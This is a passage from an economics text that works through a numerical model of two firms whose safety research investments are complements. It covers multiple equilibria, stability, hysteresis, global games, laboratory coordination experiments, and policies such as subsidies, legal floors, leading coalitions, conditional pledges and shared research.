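To find out how many equilibria there are, the modeller needs a specific profit function. Suppose that a firm investing *x* while its rival invests *y* earns

*V*(*x*, *y*) = *x*(*a* + *ky*²/(*y*² + *h*)) − *x*²/2,

with *a* = 0.6, *k* = 8.4 and *h* = 20. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data.

The term in brackets is the return on each unit of the firm's research, and *x*²/2 is the cost. If the rival does no research, the return is *a*. The rival's research, *y*, raises the return by at most *k*, and by half of *k* when *y* is √*h*, about 4.5. Because *y* is squared, the increase is S-shaped, growing slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. A safety test that several firms develop might work this way if it is unreliable until they have put a good deal of effort into it, after which further refinement adds little.

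In this model *V*₁₂ = 2*khy*/(*y*² + *h*)², which is positive whenever the rival does any research, so the investments are complements. Setting the derivative of profit with respect to *x* to zero gives the best response:

BR(*y*) = 0.6 + 8.4*y*²/(*y*² + 20).

Both firms invest *x* in equilibrium if *x* = BR(*x*). Multiplying out gives

*x*³ − 9*x*² + 20*x* − 12 = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 6) = 0,

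so the equilibria are 1, 2 and 6. As a check, BR(6) = 0.6 + 8.4 × 36/56 = 6.

Starting from zero, repeated best responses rise through 0.60, 0.75 and 0.83 toward 1. A best response never exceeds *a* + *k*, which is 9. Starting from 9, they fall through 7.34, 6.72 and 6.42 toward 6. Firms can't rule out any investment between 1 and 6 by reasoning alone. For example, investing 4 is the best choice for a firm that expects its rival to invest about 3.7. If both firms invest 4 for that reason, each finds that it underestimated the other and raises its investment.

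### Which equilibria are stable

There can be more than one equilibrium only if the best-response function has a slope of at least 1 somewhere, as Cooper and John showed. For more than one interior equilibrium, the function must also be curved, because a straight line can cross the 45-degree line only once, unless the two coincide.

The slope in the model is 336*y*/(*y*² + 20)². It exceeds 1 only when *y* is between about 1.46 and 4.18, and its maximum is 1.22. If *k* were below about 6.9, the slope would never reach 1 and there would be a single equilibrium for every value of *a*.

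The slope at an equilibrium also determines whether firms return to it after a small disturbance. If both firms move away from it by a small amount *d*, their best responses in the next round differ from the equilibrium by *d* times the slope. The gap shrinks if the slope is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

| Investment by each firm | Slope of best response | Profit of each firm | After a small disturbance |
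|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | Firms return |
| 2 | 1.17 | 2 | Firms move further away |
| 6 | 0.64 | 18 | Firms return |

The stable equilibria are therefore 1 and 6, with an unstable tipping point at 2. If both firms start at 1.9, they move to 1.88, then 1.87, and eventually down to 1. If they start at 2.1, they move to 2.12, then 2.14, and eventually up to 6. Firms that adjust only part of the way in each round take longer but reach the same equilibrium.

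If the firms start on opposite sides of the tipping point, the outcome depends on the timing of their adjustments. Suppose one invests 1 and the other 6. If they adjust at the same time, each moves to the other's level, and they swap places indefinitely. If they adjust one at a time, the first to move matches the other's level, so both end up at 1 or at 6 depending on which firm moves first. The steady convergence that Vives and Vravosinos describe starts from positions where no two firms want to move in opposite directions.

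At each equilibrium the return per unit of research equals *x*, so a firm's profit is *x*² − *x*²/2, or *x*²/2. Both firms earn 36 times as much at 6 as at 1, but even 6 falls short of the common level that would maximise their joint profit. At that level, about 9.9, each would earn about 26. Cooper and John found the same shortfall in their game.

The two gaps need different remedies. An agreement to move from 1 to 6 would be self-enforcing, because 6 is a firm's best response to 6. If the firms agreed to invest 9.9 instead, each could increase its profit by cutting back to about 7.6. Moving from the low equilibrium to the high one gives the firms roughly two thirds of the possible increase in profit. To obtain the remaining third, they would have to overcome a prisoner's dilemma.

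### Sudden jumps and hysteresis

The parameter *a* represents the incentives that do not depend on the rival, such as liability for accidents. Raising it shifts the whole best-response curve up by the same amount. The table shows how the equilibria change.

| *a* | Low equilibrium | Tipping point | High equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.22 | none | none |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 3.57 | 4.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 2.50 | 5.70 |
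| 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.52 | 6.14 |
| 0.70 | none | none | 6.26 |

As *a* rises, the low equilibrium and the tipping point approach each other. They meet where the curve just touches the 45-degree line, so its slope there is 1. This happens at an investment of about 1.46, where *a* is 1.46 − 8.4 × 1.46²/(1.46² + 20), or about 0.651. Above that value the low equilibrium no longer exists. As *a* falls, the high equilibrium and the tipping point meet at an investment of about 4.18, where *a* is about 0.263. Below that value only the low equilibrium remains.

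If an industry starts at the low level and *a* rises gradually from 0.3, investment grows from 0.35 to 1.39 by the time *a* reaches 0.65, then jumps to 6.26 by the time *a* reaches 0.7. If *a* later returns to 0.6, investment falls only to 6, although it was 1 when *a* was last at 0.6. This persistence of a change after its cause has gone is called hysteresis. Investment would return to the low level only if *a* fell below 0.263, at which point it would drop from about 4.2 to 0.3. Restoring *a* to 0.6 would then raise investment only to 1.

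When *a* is between 0.263 and 0.651, predicting investment therefore requires knowing the industry's past investment as well as its current incentives.

A small increase in *a* can trigger the jump, but investment may take a long time to reach the higher level. With *a* at 0.7, firms that start at 1 need 16 rounds of best responses to pass 2, because the curve lies only slightly above the 45-degree line in that region, and then just 11 more to reach 5. If *a* returned to 0.6 after 15 rounds, investment would still be below 2 and would fall back to 1. A new law could therefore appear to have little effect for years before research rose sharply, and repealing it during that period would undo what it had achieved.

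A steep rise in investment does not by itself show that an equilibrium has disappeared. When *k* is 6.8, each value of *a* has only one equilibrium, but in one narrow range a small increase in *a* raises investment by about 80 times as much. Investment falls back along the same path when *a* decreases. In the model, hysteresis distinguishes the disappearance of an equilibrium from a rise that is only steep.

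### Why identical firms settle at the same level

Identical firms cannot settle at different stable levels, with one investing 1 and the other 6, if each has a single best response that never falls when its rival invests more. Suppose that in equilibrium firm A invested *x* and firm B invested a smaller amount *y*. Then *x* = BR(*y*) and *y* = BR(*x*). Since *x* is larger than *y*, BR(*x*) must be at least as large as BR(*y*). So *y* must be at least as large as *x*, which contradicts the assumption that *y* is smaller.

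The argument extends to larger industries in which a firm's return depends on the total its rivals invest. If A invests more than B, then B's rivals invest more in total than A's, because the two firms have all their other rivals in common. B should therefore invest at least as much as A, which is again a contradiction. Vives and Vravosinos state the general result for strictly complementary investments that firms choose on a single scale.

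*A note on the symmetry of all Nash equilibria in games* reports that the result generally fails when choices cannot all be ranked from lower to higher on a single scale. Suppose each firm invests in both finding and repairing flaws, and one firm's finding and the other's repairing raise each other's returns as in the worked model. In one equilibrium, one firm invests 6 in finding and 1 in repairing, while its rival does the reverse. Each invests 7 in total, but they specialise even though they are identical and their investments never reduce each other's returns.

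Complementarity also reduces the effect of real differences between firms. If *a* is 0.6 for one firm and 0.5 for the other, they invest about 0.86 and 0.80 at the low equilibrium, so a difference of 0.10 in incentives produces a difference of only 0.06 in research. This happens because the firm with the stronger incentive has a rival that invests less, which lowers its return, while the other firm's return is higher because its rival invests more.

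Differences between rivals in one industry are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of multiple equilibria. If one AI developer spends five times as much on safety research as another, the two may differ in size, costs or customers, or may still be adjusting. Their investments may also be substitutes, in which case identical firms can settle at different levels. In *Research Joint Ventures* (2022), for example, only one of two firms invests in some projects, and the model does not determine which. Supporting the claim that the same incentives can sustain both a low and a high level of investment requires a comparison between whole industries, or between periods in one industry.

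If best responses rise over some ranges and fall over others, the proof no longer applies. The modeller then has to look for equilibria in which firms invest different amounts, as well as for multiple equilibria in which they all invest the same amount. Hefti's *Equilibria in symmetric games* gives a method for analysing these two possibilities separately.

### A published model with up to three equilibria

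Multiple equilibria also occur in models of ordinary corporate research, but they need not consist of a low and a high level. Oliveira, Becker Paulo and Pinto (2018), in *Cournot duopolies with investment in R&D*, found one, two or three investment equilibria depending on the parameters. Two firms first decide how much to spend on reducing their production costs, then choose their output. Spending *v* reduces a firm's unit cost from *c* by

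ε(*c* − *c*_L)*v*/(λ + *v*),

where *c*_L is the lowest attainable cost, ε is the largest share of the gap that research can close, and a lower λ means that research is more efficient. Each additional unit of spending achieves less than the last, and a firm's research has no effect on its rival's cost.

Oliveira and colleagues classify the equilibria by which firms invest. When there are two equilibria, either a different firm invests alone in each, or only one firm invests in the first and both invest in the second. When there are three, the first firm invests alone in one, the second invests alone in another, and both invest in the third. Multiple equilibria occur when initial production costs are high, a condition the researchers associate with new technologies. The range of conditions that produces multiple equilibria shrinks as the firms' products become more different.

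None of the reported overlaps includes the outcome in which neither firm invests, so the model gives no example of an industry that could settle either at no research or at research by both firms. Its equilibria with a single investor fit strategic substitutes better than complements, because a firm that lowers its cost takes sales from its rival, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when spillovers are small.

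A paper that reports "multiple equilibria" in research spending may not support the claim that an industry is stuck at a low level. Whether it does depends on which investments differ between the equilibria.

### Mistakes in counting equilibria

Some modellers assume an S-shaped best response because it produces the result they want. In the worked model, that shape comes entirely from squaring *y*. Without the squares, the best response is 0.6 + 8.4*y*/(*y* + 20). The investments are still complements at every level, but the equilibrium condition becomes (*x* − 1)(*x* + 12) = 0, whose only non-negative solution is 1. If *h* is also reduced to about 4.47, so that the rival's contribution reaches half its maximum at the same *y* as before, the only equilibrium is about 5.1. Both versions have a single equilibrium because a curve that starts above the 45-degree line and flattens throughout can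 cross it only once.

To justify an S-shape, the modeller therefore has to explain why a rival's research adds little to the firm's return when the rival does little of it, and more once the rival does a moderate amount. A seal of approval that customers ignore until several firms have it could produce this pattern. Evidence that firms invest more when their rivals do is not enough to justify the S-shape, because this happens in both versions of the model.

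Corner solutions, in which firms invest the least or the most they can, are easy to miss because setting the derivative of profit to zero does not find them. Take the same model with *a* = −3, *k* = 10 and *h* = 4, so that research loses money unless the rival does enough of it. The equation *x* = BR(*x*) then has the solutions −1, 2 and 6, but the low equilibrium is zero, because a firm whose rival does no research loses money on every unit of its own. The solution at 2 is the tipping point, because the slope of BR there is 2.5. A modeller who discards −1 because investment cannot be negative might mistake 2 for the low equilibrium.

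The rule about straight lines also has an exception at corners, where investment reaches a limit. Suppose a firm's best response is 2*y* − 1, but it cannot invest less than 0 or more than 5, perhaps because there are too few qualified researchers to hire. The line crosses the 45-degree line only at 1, which is an unstable equilibrium. But 0 and 5 are both stable equilibria. Without the limits, the best response to 0 would be −1 and the best response to 5 would be 9, so the firm invests 0 and 5 respectively. Two stable levels can therefore exist at the limits without an S-shaped best response, but the slope must still be above 1.

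The worked model has three equilibria, but an industry can settle at only two of them, because the middle one is unstable. Treating this tipping point as a lasting outcome can reverse the conclusions about policy. Near *a* = 0.6, an increase of 0.01 in *a* raises the low equilibrium by about 0.042 and the high one by about 0.028, but lowers the tipping point by about 0.06. A lower tipping point makes the high equilibrium easier to reach, because firms' investment climbs by itself once it exceeds that level. But a modeller who observes spending of 2 and chooses parameters that make 2 the middle equilibrium could wrongly conclude that stronger incentives reduce safety research.

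## Which level firms settle on, and what moves them to another

When an industry has two stable levels of safety research, the level it reaches depends on what firms expect of one another as well as on costs and rewards. Economists have proposed several rules for predicting the outcome, but these give different predictions even for the simplest case, shown in the first table above. In that case, two firms earn 6 each if both choose High and 3 each if both choose Low, while a firm that chooses High alone earns 0 and its rival earns 4.

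### How confident a firm has to be

Suppose a firm thinks its rival will choose High with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 6*p* from High and 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + *p*, from Low. High is better only if 5*p* exceeds 3, so the firm must be more than 60% confident that its rival will choose High. A firm that considers its rival's two choices equally likely expects 3 from High and 3.5 from Low, so it chooses Low.

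In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a rival equally likely to choose either action. Here, that equilibrium is both-Low. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this rule in 1988 alongside payoff dominance, which selects the equilibrium that gives every firm a higher payoff, in this case both-High. Goeree and Holt classify both rules as static, in contrast to dynamic rules, in which players learn from experience or successful behaviour spreads.

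| Rule | What decides the outcome | Prediction for the first table |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Which equilibrium pays every firm more | High |
| Risk dominance | Which choice does better against even odds | Low |
| Learning from rivals' past choices | Where firms start | High if firms start out more than 60% confident, otherwise Low |
| Evolution with occasional mistakes | How many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium | Low in the long run |

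The last prediction assumes a large population of firms that meet in pairs. If all of them choose Low, more than 60% have to switch by mistake before High becomes the better choice. If all of them choose High, Low becomes the better choice once just over 40% switch by mistake, so the population spends most of its time at Low.

These selection rules can give a different answer if the modeller simplifies the game first. In the worked model, firms settle at 1 or 6 and the tipping point is 2. If they could choose only 1 or 6, a firm would lose 12.5 by investing 6 against a rival at 1 and the same amount by investing 1 against a rival at 6, so neither equilibrium would be risk-dominant. But if firms can choose any amount, the best response to a rival that invests 6 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise is 1 + 5*p*. Two firms that each start out thinking the other is equally likely to invest 1 or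 6 therefore invest 3.5, which is above the tipping point, and climb to 6 from there. Applying a selection rule to the full model is therefore safer than applying it to a two-level version.

### Global games

In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme supplied a reason for firms to assume even odds, as risk dominance requires. The assumption can otherwise look arbitrary, because firms usually know something about their rivals. Carlsson and van Damme studied what they called global games, in which each player receives slightly different information about the payoffs. Morris and Shin (2000) survey the theory in *Global Games* and argue that many models have multiple equilibria partly because the modeller assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

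We can add an amount θ to the payoff of High, whatever the rival does. This amount might represent how much customers or courts reward careful firms.

| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses High** | 6 + θ, 6 + θ | θ, 4 |
| **A chooses Low** | 4, θ | 3, 3 |

If θ is common knowledge, both-High is an equilibrium when 6 + θ is at least 4, which means θ is at least −2. Both-Low is an equilibrium when θ is at most 3. Between −2 and 3, both are equilibria, and the model does not determine which one firms settle on.

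Now suppose that neither firm observes θ exactly. Each receives a private estimate equal to θ plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and the firms have no information about θ before they receive their estimates. A firm with an estimate below −2 chooses Low, because Low is then better even if its rival is certain to choose High.

That affects firms with slightly higher estimates. A firm whose estimate is exactly −2 thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be below −2 as above it, so it gives the rival at least a 50% chance of choosing Low, which makes High clearly the worse choice. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the same reasoning rules out High for every estimate below about −0.90. Every firm can work this out, so a firm just above −0.90 must also think its rival is fairly likely to choose Low. The next step rules out High below −0.31,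 the one after that rules it out below 0.03, and the cutoffs approach 0.5 as the steps continue.

The same argument applies to firms with high estimates. Those with estimates above 3 choose High whatever they expect other firms to do. Firms above 1.90 therefore choose High too, then firms above 1.31, and this limit also approaches 0.5. The only strategy left is to choose High when the estimate is above 0.5 and Low when it is below. The cutoff remains at 0.5 however small the errors are.

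Firms switch from Low to High at θ = 0.5. A firm that thinks the other is equally likely to choose High or Low is indifferent at that value, since High earns 3 + θ on average and Low earns 3.5. Private uncertainty about θ therefore leads firms to the risk-dominant choice. In the original table θ = 0, so a firm that estimates θ accurately chooses Low. When θ is between −2 and 0.5, firms end up at Low even though both choosing High would give them higher payoffs and would be an equilibrium if they knew θ.

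Morris and Shin give a shortcut for larger groups. A firm whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff doesn't know how its estimate ranks among the others, so it should treat every possible number of rivals choosing High as equally likely. In Sen's assurance problem, High pays off only if all the others choose it. With *n* firms, the chance of that is 1/*n*, so using the gains from the table (2 if they all do, −3 otherwise), the cutoff is 3 − 5/*n*. It is 0.5 for two firms, 2 for five and 2.5 for ten. Larger industries therefore need much stronger incentives to reach High when one careless firm can spoil the result.

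David Frankel, Morris and Ady Pauzner extended the theory in 2003 to games in which players choose among more than two levels. Small uncertainty still leaves a single outcome, but in some games that outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. A modeller who treats research spending as a continuous choice may then have to defend an assumption about errors that nobody has measured.

A single cutoff also removes hysteresis. If θ rises above 0.5 and later falls back below it, firms move to High and then return to Low. In the worked model, firms respond to what their rivals did last, so they would stay at the high level. Whether a temporary incentive has a lasting effect therefore depends on whether firms look mainly at current incentives or at one another's past behaviour.

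### When public information brings the second equilibrium back

The cutoff argument relies on each firm being unsure how its information compares with its rival's. Public information reduces that uncertainty. Suppose both firms also read a published report that estimates θ. A firm whose private estimate is lower than the report's can infer that its rival's estimate is probably higher than its own, because the rival's is probably closer to the report's. The firm no longer considers its rival's estimate equally likely to be above or below its own, and more than one cutoff can be consistent with what firms expect of each other.

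How much public information this takes can be calculated for the two-firm game. Let α be the precision of the report (one divided by the variance of its error) and β the precision of each private estimate. There is only one cutoff, whatever the report contains, if

α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)) ≤ 2π/25 ≈ 0.25.

If the public report's error has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the private errors must be below about 0.65 to rule out two stable outcomes. If the report's is 0.5, the limit for private errors falls to about 0.17, so halving the public error cuts the limit to about a quarter. When private errors exceed the limit, some reports leave two stable outcomes, as in the original game.

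Some public information also comes from the firms' own behaviour. George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning showed in 2006 that market prices can restore multiple equilibria, because traders' private information is combined in prices that everyone can see. More accurate private information therefore makes the public signal more accurate too.

Global games are therefore most convincing where firms learn about their incentives separately, for example through private talks with customers and insurers, and less convincing where firms learn mainly from published laws, court rulings and accident reports. In a small industry that journalists and regulators follow closely, private uncertainty may not remove the second equilibrium.

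### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can compare these rules directly, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows the equilibria. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment. Groups of 14 to 16 people played a minimum-effort game, each choosing a whole number from 1 to 7. A player's earnings rose with the lowest number in the group and fell with the player's own number. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone earns most when all choose 7.

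By the tenth round, all seven groups had a minimum of 1, and 72% of players were choosing 1. By contrast, Brandts and Cooper (2004) report in *A Change Would Do You Good* that two players almost always reach the highest level within ten rounds. Players who kept the same partner finished at higher levels than those who changed partners every round.

Payoff dominance predicts success in both cases, so its prediction is wrong for large groups. Crawford (1991) concluded in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that players' uncertainty about one another appeared to drive the results and that the traditional ways of selecting an equilibrium did not explain them. The effect of group size fits the assurance problem calculation above, since the chance that nobody spoils the result shrinks as the group grows.

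Brandts and Cooper asked how a group can recover after it has settled at the bottom. They put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into 58 "firms" of four "employees", who played together for 30 rounds. In each round an employee chose to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a task and earned

200 − 5 × own hours + *B* × the lowest hours in the firm,

in units worth a fifth of a cent each. The bonus rate *B* was 6 for the first ten rounds. An employee who went from 0 to 10 hours then lost 50 for certain and got back 60 if all three colleagues did the same. Going first paid only if the chance of that was at least 5/6. By round 10, 45 of the 58 firms had a minimum of zero.

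For the next ten rounds, the researchers raised *B* to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 of the firms. In 33 of these, minimum hours were higher in round 20 than in round 10. Of the 38 whose minimum had been zero, 15 had all four employees working the full 40 hours by round 20, and 11 still had a minimum of zero. In the ten firms where *B* stayed at 6, the average minimum barely changed, so a pause and a fresh announcement were not enough to raise it.

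A larger bonus did not work better. Among firms that started from zero, all four employees reached 40 hours in 7 of the 24 firms with a bonus of 14, and in 8 of the 14 firms with one of the two smaller bonuses. Brandts and Cooper kept the conclusion that large increases work no better than small ones when they published the study in 2006.

Risk dominance does not predict these recoveries. An employee who considers every number of cooperating colleagues equally likely sees a one-in-four chance that all three will cooperate, and would move from 0 to 10 hours only if *B* exceeded 20. Yet most firms improved with much smaller bonuses. Brandts and Cooper explain this by treating the bonus as a signal. All employees saw it change at the same time and could guess that the others would take the change as an occasion to try again. Employees who raised their hours sharply started the recovery, and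 it succeeded when others followed a round or two later. Simulations of standard learning models did not reproduce this later response and predicted that the firms would return to low hours.

The final ten rounds tested for hysteresis. When the researchers cut the bonus from 14 to 10, average minimum hours rose slightly. When they cut it from 14 back to 6, hours fell sharply but stayed above their original level. Eight of the ten firms whose bonus was cut to 6 had minimums above zero just before the cut. Four of them kept or regained their level, and the other four fell to a lower one. Temporary incentives can therefore have lasting effects, but much less reliably than the worked model predicts.

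### From student groups to firms

The four players in each group met repeatedly and saw one another's choices, so they resemble a handful of AI developers or aircraft makers more closely than a crowd of strangers would. Even so, most groups did not coordinate without outside help. The majority were at the lowest level after ten rounds with the low bonus, and the ten groups that kept that bonus barely improved over the next ten rounds.

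Firms could find it even harder than the students did to move to a higher level. The students knew what they would earn if everyone cooperated, whereas firms can only guess at the profits from a level of safety research that their industry has never tried. A failed attempt to lead cost a student ten cents, but a firm could lose a year's research budget and have its product delayed. The students also saw every colleague's hours. Brandts and Cooper report from a companion study that groups recovered much less often when players saw only the minimum. Rivals' safety spending is usually harder to observe than that.

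The game was also more favourable in one important respect. An employee who worked less than the others saved some effort but could not take anything from them. In many markets, a firm that spends less on safety can use the money to win its rivals' customers. The experiments don't show how firms would behave then, because a strong enough incentive to do this makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. On the other hand, unlike the students, managers can talk, hire from one another and sign contracts.

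The experiments are therefore useful mainly as evidence about which conditions help. Playing in pairs, seeing one another's choices and receiving a new incentive at the same moment all helped, but the share of student groups that recovered doesn't indicate how likely an industry would be to recover.

### A temporary subsidy

In the worked model, a subsidy of *s* per unit of research adds *s* to *a*, the part of the return that does not depend on the rival. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and both firms are at the low equilibrium, each investing 1. That equilibrium disappears when *a* exceeds about 0.651, so any subsidy above about 0.051 will move both firms to the high level if it lasts long enough. It can end once investment has passed 2, the tipping point without the subsidy.

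A larger subsidy for a shorter time costs slightly less than a smaller one for longer. With *s* = 0.1, firms that start at 1 take 16 rounds to pass 2, and the government pays each firm about 2.5 in total. With *s* = 0.4, they take three rounds and the total is about 2.1. A new government also has less time to cancel the shorter programme. Both totals are small compared with the extra 17.5 each firm earns per round at the high level, although the comparison may be less favourable for real subsidies.

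Ending the subsidy as soon as firms pass the tipping point leaves little margin. After three rounds at *s* = 0.4, each firm invests 2.12. Without the subsidy, investment rises only to 2.14 in the next round, so a small setback could start both firms' investment falling again. A fourth subsidised round costs about 1.0 more per firm and raises investment to 2.5.

If the government subsidises only one of the two firms, the rate has to exceed about 0.10 instead of 0.051, because the other firm responds only to its rival's research. The experiments suggest that when every firm gets an incentive, each firm also learns that its rivals now have a reason to move, an effect the model leaves out.

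The subsidy has no lasting effect if firms respond only to current incentives, as in a global game with a single cutoff. It also has no lasting effect in a prisoner's dilemma, where firms return to Low when the payments stop, just as they do when a penalty ends. Evaluators cannot distinguish these cases from a successful move between equilibria if the evaluation ends while firms still receive the subsidy.

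Subsidies can also fail because firms relabel product testing or security work as safety research and collect the payment without doing anything new. In the model, a subsidy collected this way does not raise *x*, so investment stays at the low level however long the subsidy lasts.

### A floor on research

A legal minimum changes a firm's choice only when the firm would otherwise invest less. With a minimum of *m*, each firm invests the higher of *m* and its best response to its rival. The outcome then depends heavily on whether the minimum is above or below the tipping point.

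With a legal floor of 1.5, both firms raise their investment from 1 to 1.5. A firm's best response to a rival investing 1.5 is 1.45, so both would cut back if the law allowed it. If the government repeals the floor, investment returns to 1.

With a floor of 2.5, a firm's best response to a rival at the minimum is 2.6. The best response to 2.6 is 2.72, and investment keeps climbing, passing 5 after 11 rounds and approaching 6. The floor soon has no effect on what firms choose, and investment would not fall if the government then removed it.

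| Floor | Best response to a rival at the floor | Where firms settle | After repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.5 | Back to 1 |
| 2.5 | 2.60 | 6 | Stay at 6 |

Even the weaker floor raises profit per firm from 0.5 to about 1.05, because each firm benefits from the other's research. But a firm that invested 1.5 alone would earn only 0.375, so neither firm would gain by adopting the standard voluntarily while the other did not.

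Nobody can observe the tipping point directly. If firms comply with a floor of 1.5 and do no more, a regulator can't tell whether a slightly higher floor would lead them to keep raising their investment. The regulator might conclude that floors do not work, when this one was only too low. Combining instruments can reduce this risk. If a subsidy raises *a* from 0.60 to 0.65, the tipping point falls from 2 to about 1.52, so a floor of 1.6 is just high enough.

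In a prisoner's dilemma, a floor on safety investment works only while someone checks compliance. In the second table, a rule that requires High raises both firms' profits from 3 to 6, but each firm could earn 7 by staying Low while its rival complies. Checking spending is not enough if firms can meet the minimum with research that has little value. If the firms' investments are substitutes, a floor may also lead a firm already above it to cut back as the others are forced to invest more.

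### A leading coalition

Moving some of the firms is sometimes enough to move the rest. *Supermodularity and Tipping* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2006) models firms that each choose whether to invest. Their investments are complements, and there is one equilibrium where all of them invest and another where none do. A tipping set is a group of firms such that, if they all commit to investing, the only equilibrium is for every other firm to invest too.

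Such a group always exists under these assumptions. A firm's gain from investing is negative when none of its rivals invest, because none-invest is an equilibrium, and positive when all of them do, because all-invest is one too. The gain must therefore change sign at some point as rivals switch one by one. It is more useful to know how small the group can be.

Heal and Kunreuther find that the smallest tipping set, meaning the smallest group of firms whose investment leads all the others to invest, consists of the firms with the largest effects on others. This holds when a firm's switch to investing raises every other firm's gain from investing by the same amount, whatever the rest are doing. Suppose five firms would each lose 3 by investing alone, and investing by each raises every other firm's gain by 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively. If the first two firms invest, they raise the others'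 gains by 3.5, which outweighs the loss of 3, so the other three follow. If the last three invest instead, they are a majority but raise the others' gains by only 2, so neither of the first two follows.

In the airline model, the best leaders are therefore the airlines most likely to pass a bomb on to others, because their precautions have the greatest effect on other airlines' precautions. The best leaders are not necessarily the firms with the largest budgets or the best safety records. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) show in *Modeling Interdependent Risks* that the smallest coalition in their model is also the cheapest to move.

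A single firm can sometimes start a cascade, in which its switch to investing leads a second firm to switch, the two together lead a third to switch, and so on. Suppose each switch raises the other firms' gains from investing by 1, and four firms would lose 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 by investing alone. If a fifth firm invests, the first of the four follows, then the second, then the third and fourth. But if the second firm's loss were 2.5 instead of 1.5, the cascade would stop after the first firm. A small error in estimating one firm's incentives can therefore change the forecast from all four firms following to only one.

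In the worked model, one committed firm is enough to move both to higher investment. If A invests 2.5 while B is still at 1, A loses 0.625 in that round instead of earning 0.5. Once B has responded with 2.6, A earns about 3.7. But A has to stay at 2.5 until B responds. If A invests 2.5 for only one round and then returns to its best response, B moves up just as A moves down, and the firms keep alternating between high and low investment. Each extra round in which B fails to notice, or doubts that A will continue, also leaves A another 1.125 worse off than if it had invested 1.

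Each member of a coalition would rather have another firm take the early losses, so potential leaders may all wait. In Sen's assurance problem, the coalition also has to include every firm but one. In a prisoner's dilemma, no coalition is large enough, because a firm never gains from investing, however many others invest.

Tipping an industry does not always help it. Heal and Kunreuther note that their results do not require the all-invest equilibrium to be the better one. In the burglar alarm example, when one household buys an alarm, alarms become worthwhile for both neighbours, and all three end up worse off. A coalition that strengthens safeguards against misuse could start the same kind of race if attackers move to the remaining firm with the weakest safeguards.

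### Pledges that depend on other firms' pledges

Firms may try to avoid the risk of leading by announcing that they will go High together. A firm that believes its rival's announcement has good reason to go High too. But with the payoffs in the first table, it has little reason to believe the announcement, because even a rival that intends to stay Low wants the firm to expect High and so go High itself. That rival earns 4 if the firm goes High and 3 if the firm stays Low.

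Morris and Shin describe the general condition for honest communication, using a game in which each player also receives a fixed amount whenever the other invests. If that amount is zero or negative, players can honestly share what they know and coordinate on the better outcome. If it is positive, as when a firm's safety research benefits its rivals, each player wants to encourage the other to invest whatever its own plans. Full honesty is then not an equilibrium, although less informative messages may still help.

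Suppose each firm can sign a conditional pledge, a contract that binds it to High only if the other firm signs too. If the other firm signs, a firm earns 6 by signing and 3 by refusing, because refusing leaves both at Low. If the other firm refuses, both stay at Low and earn 3 whether or not the first firm signs. A firm never loses by signing, so it no longer needs to be 60% confident that its rival will choose High.

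The same contract works in the prisoner's dilemma if a court or regulator can enforce it, since each firm then compares 6 with 3 there too. Without enforcement, firms would keep to the contract only in the game shown in the first table.

Repeated interaction can enforce a pledge without a court. Suppose both firms pledge to choose High every year for as long as the other has done so, and to choose Low for good after any breach. Let *d* be the value a firm places today on a dollar next year. With the payoffs in the second table, keeping the pledge is worth 6/(1 − *d*). Breaking it earns 7 once and 3 every year after, which is worth 7 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good if *d* is at least 0.25, a condition most firms would easily meet. If a breach stays hidden for *t* years, the firm earns 7 in each of them, and *d*^*t* must be at least 0.25. For two years, *d* must be at least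 0.5.

Even when firms are patient enough to keep the pledge, it only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. All firms choosing Low every year is still an equilibrium, so a firm has reason to start with High only if it expects its rivals to do the same.

Whether such a pledge works depends on several details. If it takes effect only when every firm signs, a single firm can block it by refusing. If it takes effect when most firms sign, the others may benefit without signing, and in a prisoner's dilemma every firm would prefer to be one of them. Signing also changes nothing for a firm that expects nobody else to sign, so firms may leave a harmless contract unsigned. Finally, the condition must be something rivals can verify. "We will invest if others invest" is hard to enforce when each firm decides what counts as safety research.

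A conditional pledge protects a firm from going first, but it also releases the firm when too many others drop out. Suppose five firms each promise High as long as at least three of the others choose it. If one firm leaves, the other four stay because each still has three High rivals. If a second leaves, the remaining three have only two High rivals each, so all three are released at once. An unconditional commitment by one or two firms would be riskier for them but could stop the collapse at that point. With two firms permanently committed, every other firm needs only one more High rival to meet the same condition.

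## What research cooperation changes

A pledge changes how much firms promise to spend, but each firm still runs its own laboratory and keeps its results private. Firms can also cooperate on the research itself. They can share results while each sets its own budget, set their budgets together while each keeps its results private, or pay jointly for one laboratory. People call all three "joint research", but they affect incentives differently, and some can reduce research.

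The worked model, in which firms settle at either 1 or 6 and the tipping point is 2, helps to show the differences.

### Sharing results

In the model, *k* is the most that a rival's research can add to the return on each unit of a firm's own research, and it is set at 8.4. If firms share test data, code and records of failed attempts as well as published findings, *k* should rise. The low equilibrium disappears once *k* exceeds about 8.98, an increase of only 7%. At *k* = 9, the only remaining equilibrium is about 7.0, where each firm earns about 24, compared with 0.5 at the old low equilibrium.

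However, a small increase in *k* works very slowly. Firms that start at 1 need well over a hundred rounds of best responses to pass 2 at *k* = 9, but only ten at *k* = 10. Once past 2, they would be above the original tipping point, so they could stop sharing and still climb to 6.

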